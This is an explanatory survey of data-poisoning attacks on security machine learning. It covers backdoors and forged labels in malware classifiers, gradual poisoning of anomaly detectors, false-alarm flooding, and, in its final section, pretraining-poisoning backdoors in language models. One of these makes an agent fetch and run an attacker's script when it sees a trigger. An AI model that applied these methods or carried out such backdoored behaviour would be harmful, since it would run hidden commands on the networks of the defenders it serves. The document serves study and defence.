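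This method requires querying the model many times. The search tries 20 versions of a file in each of 50 rounds, which takes about 1,000 queries per file, or 320,000 for 320 files. An attacker can do that with a copy of a commercial product, but would find it very hard against a private model on a guarded network.

A benign file that resembles malware could also lose its benign label. Xin and colleagues checked this by submitting 200 of their altered programs to VirusTotal. Only 1 per cent drew enough warnings to count as malicious in EMBER2024. But a single warning keeps a file out of that dataset's benign class, and the programs drew about half a warning each on average, so up to roughly half of them could have been excluded. An attacker could make up for this by submitting more files, or by checking them first and uploading only those that no product flags.

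### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows which features the vendor extracts. In the experiments of Severi and colleagues, even the attacker who could only query the model knew the features, and the paper lists this as a limitation. EMBER's features are public, but a vendor's may not be. An attacker can guess some of them, because every Windows program has a size, a timestamp and a list of sections. Someone who can buy the product may learn more by taking it apart, as Skylight did with Cylance.

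The experiments also put the poisoned files straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them selected. According to *Trident* (2026), experts usually label the new samples for each retraining, often after software has picked out files that differ from the older data. A poisoned file therefore has to look unusual enough for the software to pick it, yet ordinary enough for the expert to accept it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes attacks that work on a classifier but do not work well on the software that looks for such differences. Vendors may also discard near-duplicates, as the EMBER2024 team did, in which case the attacker would need many different marked programs rather than thousands of copies of one.

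It is also unclear how many poisoned files an attacker would need at a vendor's scale. Severi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned files but kept the training set at 600,000 files, so their results cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned files or on their share of the set. If it depends on the share, an attack at Jigsaw Puzzle's rate of 0.1 per cent would take 100,000 files in a training set of 100 million. A state could generate and upload that many, but they would have to be varied enough to pass as ordinary software and come from enough different accounts to avoid attention. If it depends on the number, a few thousand might be enough.

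The tests also don't show whether a backdoor would keep working over time. Yang and colleagues divided their apps at random between training and testing, so the malware that the backdoor protected came from the same 22 months as the training data. A state that plants a backdoor today would use it on malware written later, which may no longer share the traits that the trigger relies on. The experiments in *Jigsaw Puzzle* and *RAMP* measure success right after the poisoned training and don't test whether a later update would weaken the backdoor.

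Each attack targeted a single classifier that examines files without running them. Commercial products often use such a classifier as a first check, alongside signatures and monitoring of what programs do. A backdoor in the classifier gets the malware past that check, but the attacker still has to evade the others.

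## Can an attacker forge the labels that malware detectors learn from?

A clean-label backdoor relies on antivirus products to label the attacker's files correctly. Two research teams have instead tried to make the products assign wrong labels. A model trained on those labels would learn the same mistakes.

### Turning many verdicts into one label

The antivirus products on VirusTotal often disagree, so whoever builds a training set has to decide how many of them must flag a file before it counts as malicious. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found no common rule. A single flag was enough in 50 papers. Nine required two to four flags, 15 set the threshold at five or more, and eight used a percentage of the products. Ten trusted only a few hand-picked products,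 which differed from paper to paper.

The rule can change even between editions of one dataset. According to *EMBERSim* (2023), more than 40 products had flagged each malicious file in the original EMBER, while Joyce and colleagues required only five unrelated products to flag a file for EMBER2024. A harmless file that 20 products wrongly flag could therefore be labelled malware in the newer dataset but not in the older one.

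Verdicts also change over time. Zhu and colleagues had 65 products rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year, and over half of the verdict changes reversed the next day. The combined label stayed fairly stable at any threshold from two to 39 flags, but 104 of the 115 papers had looked at each file's verdicts only once. VirusTotal also adds products to its reports and removes others, which mostly affects the labels of recent malware, according to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020).

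A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found groups of antivirus products whose verdicts tend to change together, so five products flagging a file may amount to fewer than five independent detections.

Models get these labels from shared datasets. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzle*, lists several datasets that took their labels from one antivirus vendor or from many. Lan and colleagues do not assume that the large antivirus vendors train their main products this way. The more likely victims are organisations that build their own detectors from shared data, which could include a government agency or a small security company.

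### Why a small edit can flip a label

Many antivirus verdicts still depend on signatures, which match specific bytes in a file. If an attacker changes a few of those bytes, the signature no longer matches, and the product may treat the file as clean.

A learned classifier usually combines features of the whole file, such as the frequency of each byte value. Changing nine bytes may flip the antivirus label, but in a file of one million bytes it shifts any of those frequencies by at most 0.0009 percentage points.

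An attacker can use this difference in two ways. Breaking the signatures in a piece of malware can get it labelled benign, and adding a known malicious pattern to a harmless program can get it labelled malicious. Either way, the training set then contains a mislabelled file that closely resembles the original. With enough of these files, the model learns to misclassify the original too.

This is targeted poisoning, so there is no trigger, and the attacker does not need to alter the target itself.

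### AndroVenom and the part of an app that models ignore

Lan and colleagues built AndroVenom, a system that makes harmless Android apps look malicious but does not make malicious ones look harmless. An Android app is a package of files. Common feature extractors read its code and list of permissions but skip the folder of resources, such as images and screen layouts. The team put a tiny file that antivirus products already recognise as malicious into that folder. The file does nothing there and leaves the extracted features unchanged, but the products flag the app.

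The team uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and on average 13 of 62 products flagged each one. It also uploaded 20,284 apps that it had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No product flagged any of those, so the malicious file must have caused the alarms. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the team's request.

Lan and colleagues only simulated the effect on training, because they did not want to pollute a source that other people use. They used about 40,000 apps and five models, with TikTok as the target. They made slightly different versions of TikTok's features, labelled them malicious and added them to the training data. Five versions, or 0.015 per cent of the training set, were enough to make four of the models flag the real TikTok every time and the fifth 80 per cent of the time.

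Those results are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign apps. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, which is closer to what many products need, the attack worked with five versions between 0 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. One model never flagged TikTok at that threshold, even with 1,000 versions in the training data.

The team also tried availability poisoning by labelling randomly chosen benign apps as malicious. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and the stricter threshold, a neural network's detection rate fell from 55 to 43 per cent, while that of a model built from decision trees fell by about one percentage point.

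Developers could make AndroVenom much less effective by including the resource folder in their features. The added file would then change those features, so the poisoned copies would match the original less closely.

### Bi-Iocane

Yang, Wang and colleagues designed their system, Bi-Iocane, to work in both directions and without a blind spot of this kind. They assume an attacker who can submit files to antivirus products and read the verdicts, but who knows nothing about the victim's model, features or training data. The victim is anyone who collects files and labels from those products and trains on them.

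Bi-Iocane uses trial and error to find the bytes that a product's verdict depends on. It changes parts of a malicious file and checks whether the product still flags it. It can then overwrite those bytes in the malware, or copy the bytes around them into a harmless program.

The team tested this on 13 commercial and free Windows antivirus products on its own computer. Attacking one product at a time, it got malware labelled benign in 91 per cent of attempts on average, and in 83 per cent against the most resistant product. It changed only about nine bytes per million. Getting harmless programs labelled malicious was less reliable. The team found usable patterns for ten of the 13 products and succeeded 86 per cent of the time with those. Counting the other three as complete failures lowers the average to 66 per cent.

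To imitate VirusTotal, the team then combined the 13 products into one labelling service, which labelled a file benign only if all 13 passed it. The team chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. For each target, it created up to 100 poisoned files, all slight variations on one file with a flipped label. It added these to a training set of about 169,000 Windows programs and trained eight detectors from scratch.

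The detectors use six kinds of features: summary statistics, raw bytes, file structure, instruction sequences, graphs of how the program's parts connect, and images made from the file's bytes. The table gives the average attack success rate across all eight detectors.

| Poisoned files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Malware that passed as benign | Harmless programs flagged as malicious | Both together |
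|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97% | 88% | 92% |

The paper's main result is a 92.08 per cent success rate with 0.06 per cent of the training data poisoned per target. The least affected detector made the intended mistake on 87 per cent of the targets, and two made it on all of them. But the team poisoned the training set for all 60 targets at once, so the attacker controlled 3.7 per cent of the data, several times the 1 per cent used in many backdoor experiments.

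Two smaller tests suggest that the poisoned files for one target can be enough on their own. The team poisoned the training set for only the WannaCry ransomware in the first test and only the main scanning program of a commercial antivirus product in the second. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misjudged the target in each test. With five, four detectors misjudged WannaCry and six misjudged the antivirus program.

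The poisoned detectors remained accurate on other files. Their F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged at least 97.28 per cent in every poisoned setting, compared with 97.43 per cent for the clean detectors. A developer would probably not notice the difference. The team also tried six published defences against poisoning, but the attack still succeeded 82 per cent of the time against the most effective one.

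The team used real antivirus products and detectors but simulated the route between them by adding the poisoned files directly to the training set. The results therefore apply only if a victim collects the files and keeps their forged labels. The labelling rule also made it easier to get a harmless program labelled malicious than the reverse, since a flag from just one product was enough.

But malware had to get past all 13 products. The team managed this for its 30 targets but does not report how often it would work for malware in general. If the 91 per cent success rate applied to each product independently, the chance of getting past all of them would be 0.91¹³, or about 29 per cent. The true figure may well be higher, because products often agree.

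### The test on VirusTotal

Yang, Wang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered programs of each kind to VirusTotal itself. No product had flagged the original harmless programs, but an average of 25.9 products flagged the altered versions. That average is well above the threshold used in EMBER2024 and in most of the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, but below the 40 flags that the original EMBER required.

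For malware, the average number of flags fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but these files would still have counted as malware under EMBER2024's rule. Bi-Iocane therefore failed to get malware labelled benign on the real platform, though it did get harmless software labelled malicious.

The team had prepared the files against only 13 products. It estimates that covering about 70 would still change less than 0.1 per cent of a file, but acknowledges that this does not prove complete evasion. Getting past every product is probably harder than keeping the changes small. If the attacker had an independent 91 per cent chance against each of the 52 products that flagged a typical original, the chance of getting past them all would be 0.91⁵², or about 0.7 per cent. The chance would be higher if the products tended to agree, and an attacker could try many pieces of malware and keep the ones that worked.

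However, practising on installed copies of the products may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues tested ransomware they had disguised on 36 installed products and on the versions that run on VirusTotal. The two versions disagreed on 25 to 29 per cent of the files on average. The altered malware would also have to stay undetected until the dataset's builders collected the final verdicts, and by then vendors would probably have updated their products.

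### Would anyone notice 600 similar files?

Suppose a company trains its detector on one million files. At a poisoning rate of 0.06 per cent per target, the attacker needs 600 poisoned files for each target, or 6,000 for ten targets. The Bi-Iocane experiments also leave open the possibility that the number of poisoned files matters rather than their share, in which case 100 per target might be enough.

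Six hundred similar files would probably not stand out on VirusTotal by their number alone. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) studied a year of submissions and found that about one million new files were arriving each day by the end of 2021. It grouped files with the same structural fingerprint, a short code that VirusTotal computes from features such as a program's sections and the functions it uses. The average group had 12.7 files and the largest had 3.3 million. About 1,500 malware families had at least 1,000 files each.

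If a company that buys these files discarded any that had never appeared on a real computer, it would lose nearly all its malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared the submissions with records from tens of millions of computers protected by a large security vendor, and found only 1.8 per cent of the flagged files in both.

Removing near-duplicates, as EMBER2024 did, is more promising. EMBER2024 compared files only within the same week, so if its filter recognised the attacker's variants, at most one per target could enter each week, or 52 over the year of training data. The attacker might have to upload many copies to get even that one selected, because EMBER2024 drew files at random and took only 15,000 benign programs a week in the most common Windows format.

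Fifty-two files in EMBER2024's training set of 2.6 million is a poisoning rate of 0.002 per cent, half the lowest rate in the Bi-Iocane experiments. But if the number of files matters rather than the rate, 52 is about as many as gave Bi-Iocane an 83 per cent success rate. The attacker could also make the variants less alike to get around the filter, but the variants might then differ too much from the target to mislead the model. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not test their attack against duplicate filtering, though they recommend that developers limit the number or weight of very similar files.

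Comparing the labels of similar files could expose malware with a forged benign label. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 190,000 files with no flags in groups where at least half of the files had four or more. One group contained 13,172 Android apps, only five of which had no flags. Malware altered by Bi-Iocane might stand out in the same way if it were grouped with unaltered versions.

The check is practical, since grouping all 235 million files took about 15 hours, but it would miss many cases. In a test on known Windows malware, the files in a group nearly always belonged to the same family, but most families were split across many groups.

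### Which direction would suit a state?

To get its malware accepted as benign, a state would have to upload many files that closely resemble it, which would expose secret malware because customers who pay for VirusTotal's feed can download the files. If antivirus products already know the malware, the forged labels mislead only the learned detector, and a product with a matching signature will still catch the original. Forging benign labels is therefore useful mainly against a defender that relies on a learned detector alone. A backdoor planted with harmless files avoids exposing the malware, because the attacker can keep it private until the operation.

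An attacker can get someone else's software labelled malicious without revealing anything about their own tools, and both teams showed on VirusTotal that they could forge this kind of label. A state could use forged labels to make an adversary's detectors block a particular program, perhaps even a security product. Lan and colleagues suggest that a government could also use them to censor legitimate software under the pretext of national security.

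The victim would probably find out quickly, because users would complain when a program they relied on stopped working. The vendor could then add the program to a list of trusted software. Lan and colleagues point out that changing an Android app invalidates its digital signature, so a list based on the original signatures would protect the genuine app but not the attacker's modified copies.

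## Can poisoning wear down a defence without any backdoor?

The forged-label experiments mostly targeted particular programs. Availability poisoning does broader damage. An attacker can also exploit how a defence keeps learning or how people respond to its alarms.

### Mislabelled malware in bulk

David Košťál and Martin Jureček of the Czech Technical University in Prague studied what happens when disguised malware enters a training set under the wrong label. For *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, they took Windows malware from RawMal-TF, a public collection, and used five automatic tools to modify it so that it would get past a classifier. The tools make changes such as adding unused sections, appending harmless content or compressing the file. One of the two resulting datasets contains 44,347 modified programs from 17 malware families.

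The pair then trained LightGBM models on the original collection plus some of the modified programs. They varied the modified programs' share of the training data from 0.1 to 20 per cent, and the fraction of them falsely labelled benign from none to all. This gave 99 models per dataset. For each model, they measured the evasion rate, which is the share of other modified programs it classified as benign, and its performance on unmodified files.

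A model trained without any modified programs had an evasion rate of 26.1 per cent. When falsely labelled modified programs made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, the rate rose to 92.8 per cent. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 in both cases, so a vendor that tracked only this score would have seen no change.

This is narrower than strict availability poisoning, because the model became much worse at detecting one broad class of malware but stayed as good as before on ordinary files. The same tools also produced both the poisoned programs and the test programs, and one tool produced nearly half the dataset. The model may simply have learned to associate traces of those tools with harmless software. If so, the traces worked much like a trigger, and the poisoning might not have helped malware disguised in some other way to evade detection.

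The least realistic assumption is that every modified program gets a false label. On VirusTotal, most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček checked resisted the modified programs well, and Bi-Iocane failed to get malware labelled benign. Even when only a fifth of the modified programs had false labels, the evasion rate was well above 26.1 per cent at every poisoning rate tested. But when a tenth or fewer did, adding the programs generally improved the model, because the correctly labelled ones trained it to recognise disguised malware. An attacker who adds many modified malware samples to a repository but fools few of the labellers could therefore strengthen the defence.

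The dataset was also unusually uniform, and the clean model trained on it caught only 27.5 per cent of the malware in the second, more varied dataset. A clean model trained on that second dataset already missed 72.9 per cent of modified programs, which left less room for poisoning to raise the miss rate. The pair had no dates for the files, so they could not test the models on malware newer than the training data, and they did not check that the modified programs still ran. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily an outsider could cause this much damage.

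### Shifting what counts as normal

Many intrusion detectors work without examples of attacks. These anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. Normal activity changes, for instance when an organisation installs new software, so the defender has to keep retraining the detector. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents a detector for activity on individual computers, criticises most earlier systems of its kind for ignoring this problem.

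An intruder can exploit the retraining by changing their behaviour in small steps. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes this as habituating the detector to the attacker's presence.

Suppose that a server normally sends out 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, and a detector raises an alarm when the daily total exceeds a threshold of 120 GB. Every ten days, the defender resets the threshold to 1.2 times the average of the past ten days. An intruder wants to steal 100 GB in one day, which would bring that day's total to 200 GB and set off the alarm. So the intruder first sends meaningless data, just enough to bring the total up to the threshold but not over it. If the intruder does this on a share p of the days, then

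new threshold = 1.2 × [(1 − p) × 100 + p × old threshold].

| | Intruder active every day | Active on half the days | Active on one day in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the start | 120 GB | 120 GB | 120 GB |
| After one retraining | 144 GB | 132 GB | 124.8 GB |
| After two | 172.8 GB | 139.2 GB | 126.0 GB |
| After three | 207.4 GB | 143.5 GB | 126.2 GB |
| Highest it can go | no limit | 150 GB | 126.3 GB |

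An intruder who is active every day can steal the data after a month without setting off an alarm, but one who is active on half the days or fewer can never steal it all at once without triggering one, because normal activity on the other days pulls the average back down.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), by Kloft and Laskov, analyses this problem for a detector that compares new traffic with the centre of past traffic. It first assumes that the attacker controls all the traffic, and then only a fixed fraction. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the analysis showed that poisoning can succeed if nothing constrains the attacker, but suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. Tests with real web traffic and exploits agreed with the predicted limits.

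A detector is also harder to poison if it keeps its old data. Suppose that a detector averages 10,000 past observations to find the centre, accepts anything within a fixed distance of it, and never discards data. An observation that the attacker places at the edge moves the centre by only about one ten-thousandth of that distance, and the steps get smaller as data accumulates. If all the new observations come from the attacker, the attacker needs about 17,000 to move the centre by the full distance and about 64,000 to move it twice as far. However, a detector that keeps all its data is slow to adjust to legitimate changes.

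### Experiments on networks and industrial plants

An early demonstration used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector in Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used traffic volumes on 54 links, averaged over five-minute intervals. It relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. The detector treated variation along the four main directions as normal and raised an alarm if too much was left over:

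‖y − Py‖² > threshold

Here y lists how far each link's volume is from its average, and Py is the part of y that lies along the four normal directions.

The attacker controls one hub and plans a denial-of-service attack that will flood a victim with traffic along a certain path through the network. A week beforehand, the hub starts sending meaningless traffic along that path in widely varying amounts. Because PCA follows the largest variations, the directions it treats as normal tilt towards the path, and less of the later flood falls outside them to set off the alarm.

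The clean detector missed 4 per cent of these attacks. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the path's links for a week doubled that figure, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. In a slower version, which Rubinstein and colleagues called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the volume by 5 per cent a week, a rise operators could easily mistake for ordinary growth. After three weeks, an attack had a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

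Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested three poisoning schemes in *Antidote* (2009) and proposed replacing the detector with one that used robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. The 2017 survey reports that poisoning had little effect on the new detector. The original attack therefore exploited a weakness of ordinary PCA that not every anomaly detector shares.

Research on industrial plants has also had mixed results. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported that detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal data, were robust to gradual poisoning. They and Battista Biggio later described a successful attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). The attacker sends false sensor readings, such as a wrong water level, and shifts them gradually until the detector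 accepts one that would once have raised an alarm. Each shift has to be small because the defender retrains only on data that raised no alarm. An attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to repeat the false readings many times.

An intruder who is already inside when the defender first records normal activity may not need to shift the detector's baseline, because the first model will be trained on the intrusion as part of normal activity. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that most research on poisoning these detectors has focused on retraining after deployment, and much less on contamination of the original training data.

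Some newer detectors keep a sample of old data, called a replay buffer, and train on it again at every update to keep recognising earlier attacks. Any poisoned data in the buffer is therefore reused too. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that the damage from one mislabelled example in the buffer compounds with each update. *ACORN-IDS* (2026) describes a design that might limit gradual poisoning. The system learns features from new, unlabelled traffic, but fits its PCA model of normal traffic only to a small set known to be clean. An attacker could still try to influence the features.

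Gradual poisoning is hard to see in the figures a defender is likely to monitor. The detector raises no extra alarms, and the defender may have no recent labelled attacks to test it on. Replaying a fixed set of old attacks after each retraining would help. In the server example, a recorded day of 150 GB would still set off the alarm after the first retraining but not after the second. The missed alarm would warn the defender before the intruder could take the 100 GB at once.

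### Detectors that several organisations train together

Organisations that do not want to share their network records can train a detector together through federated learning. Each one trains a model on its own data and sends only the model, or the changes to it, to a central server, which combines them and sends the result back. Hoffman warns that an attacker could break into one participant's network and poison the model there, weakening the defences of all the others. Similarly, if a vendor trains on data from all its customers, a government customer's security depends partly on what happens in the networks of unrelated companies.

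In one experiment, a single dishonest participant did little damage to a jointly trained intrusion detector. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, trained the detector with three participants and flipped 60 per cent of one participant's training labels. The accuracy of that participant's own model fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the joint detector's accuracy stayed stable without any special defence. The drop in the participant's accuracy could also help the others identify the attacker.

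The system in this test combined the participants' decision trees into one large forest, so trees from honest participants could outvote the bad ones. Many federated systems instead average the models' parameters, a case Muallem and colleagues leave to future work. With a plain average, one participant can have far more influence. If two honest participants each submit a change of +1 to a parameter, an attacker can bring the average change to zero by submitting −2, without flipping any labels.

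Crude mislabelling may also be ineffective in larger groups. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites evidence that combining many participants' updates can dilute its effect. The review also describes filters that cut the success of some attacks to almost nothing without changing ordinary accuracy. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports that its intrusion detector, which audits participants' updates, remained robust at an attack rate of 50 per cent. But these are tests of known attacks, and a state that knew how a filter worked could design its updates to pass it.

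### Making operators distrust the alarms

Attackers can get past a detector that misses nothing if they can get people to ignore it. Intrusion detectors are vulnerable to this because most of their alarms are already false. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, notes that the share of false alarms often exceeds 95 per cent. It also cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

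This happens even with an accurate detector, because harmless activity vastly outnumbers attacks. Overlooking that imbalance is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in a paper listed in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). Suppose an organisation's computers encounter one million new files a day, 50 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. An attacker then poisons the training data, raising the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent.

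| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught per day | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms per day | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Staff time at ten minutes per alarm | about 174 hours | about 841 hours |
| Overall accuracy | 99.90% | 99.50% |

The model catches the same amount of malware as before, and its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. But an organisation that needed about 22 people working eight-hour days to check every alarm would now need about 105. It would probably leave most alarms unchecked or raise the detection threshold, and either choice would let real malware through.

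Adding more security tools does not solve this problem. Hoffman explains that vendors who use machine learning in a limited role, alongside other methods, generally do not see attacks on their models as a significant threat, since another tool may catch what the model misses. But a second tool cannot prevent the first from raising false alarms. The organisation can filter out some false alarms by acting only when both tools agree, but this lets through any attack that only one of them detects.

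Poisoning can make a defence produce false alarms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its user's mail, useless. Mason (2008), in a message to the filter's mailing list titled *interesting paper*, summarised the method as sending spam that contains huge dictionaries. The user correctly marks these messages as spam, and the filter then treats the ordinary words in them as signs of spam.

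A simplified calculation shows why so few messages are enough. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and the word "audit" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and one of the spam ones. If the filter scores a word by comparing these two frequencies, "audit" gets a spam score of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 9 per cent. The attacker now sends 20 messages that each contain the whole dictionary. The word then appears in 21 of 1,020 spam messages, and its score rises to 67 per cent. The same happens to thousands of other words, so the filter starts to send legitimate mail to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues also showed that a more focused version of the attack could block particular messages.

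Malware detectors are vulnerable to the same kind of attack if someone can get harmless files labelled malicious, as both forged-label teams did on VirusTotal. Former employees accused the Russian security company Kaspersky of using false labels against its competitors, but the company denied it.

False alarms can also leave a lasting gap in a defence. When a detection rule raises too many of them, analysts usually add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a certain program or situation. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1 per cent would also cover a program that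 an intruder without special privileges had named to match.

People wrote these rules by hand, and the study looked at routine maintenance rather than attacks, but it suggests a way to exploit false alarms. An attacker could trigger false alarms about a harmless program, wait for the defender to exclude it, and then give malware the same name. The exclusion would probably remain after the defender cleaned the training data.

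A flood of false alarms is the easiest of these attacks to notice, because it disrupts the work of analysts and users straight away. They may not recognise it as an attack, since a faulty update or a change in ordinary software can have the same effect. The vendor can also go back to an earlier model if it still has one from before the poisoning. False alarms are therefore a worse choice than a backdoor for an attacker who needs a defence to stay weak for years. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, and performance on clean traffic stayed close to normal. But an attacker who needs the defence disabled for only a few days may not mind if the defenders notice, as long as they respond by switching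 it off.

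## How much poisoned text does it take to backdoor a language model used for security work?

Most of the defences described so far score a file or a connection. Security teams also use language models to write and review code, sort alerts by urgency and explain what a suspicious program does. Some of these models work as agents, which can also run commands on a computer.

The damage a backdoor could do depends on the model's job. A model that writes code could insert a vulnerability, and one that reviews code could overlook one. A model that sorts alerts could rank an intrusion as routine whenever the trigger appeared in the log. One that analyses malware could describe a spying program as a harmless utility. An agent could run a command the attacker chose on the defender's network.

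The attacker often writes part of what these models read. An intruder picks file names that end up in logs, and a malware author can put any text into a program, so getting the trigger to the model is fairly easy. But the attacker can also use the same text for evasion by hiding an instruction in it that the model may follow, which researchers call prompt injection. As with malware classifiers, poisoning is worth the effort mainly where evasion is unreliable.

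Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, it learns from smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A security company can then fine-tune the model for its own work. Anyone can publish text on the web, so an attacker could get poisoned text into the pretraining data, though it would probably be a tiny share of the total.

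### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

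The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. It also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

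Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

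Here p is the probability that a model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the next token is, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

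The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the association.

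The malware experiments did not settle whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned files or on their share of the training data. This result suggests that the number matters, but it may not apply to malware classifiers. A trigger made of common feature values also occurs in unpoisoned training files, including some malicious ones, and having more of those malicious files could weaken the backdoor.

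### From gibberish to harmful commands

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it during pretraining. It is a weak stand-in for sabotage, since an analyst whose assistant suddenly produces nonsense will notice and use another tool. A saboteur would usually need the model to give a plausible wrong answer, and the backdoor would have to survive post-training.

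Their own tests suggest that this second condition is hard to meet. When they trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30 per cent. However, these examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a defender who does not know what a backdoor does cannot target the training so well.

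Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and a fuller training process. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, having poisoned 0.1 per cent of it, or about 500,000 documents. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

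They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's machines. A state could use the second kind to target one organisation by choosing a name found only on its network.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
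|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are for finished agents, and they overstate how often a single try would succeed. The team gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted a success if any of them contained the command. An agent that ran the command in only 8 per cent of tries could therefore score 92.7 per cent. An 8 per cent rate might be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up many times a day, but not for one with a single chance.

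The backdoors were well hidden. The poisoned agents never ran the command when given a set of ordinary test requests, and their general abilities matched those of clean models.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations in which a user mentions the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, that the command goes with the trigger. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose documents succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time and the conversations 3.2 per cent. The team suggests that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not correct a false belief.

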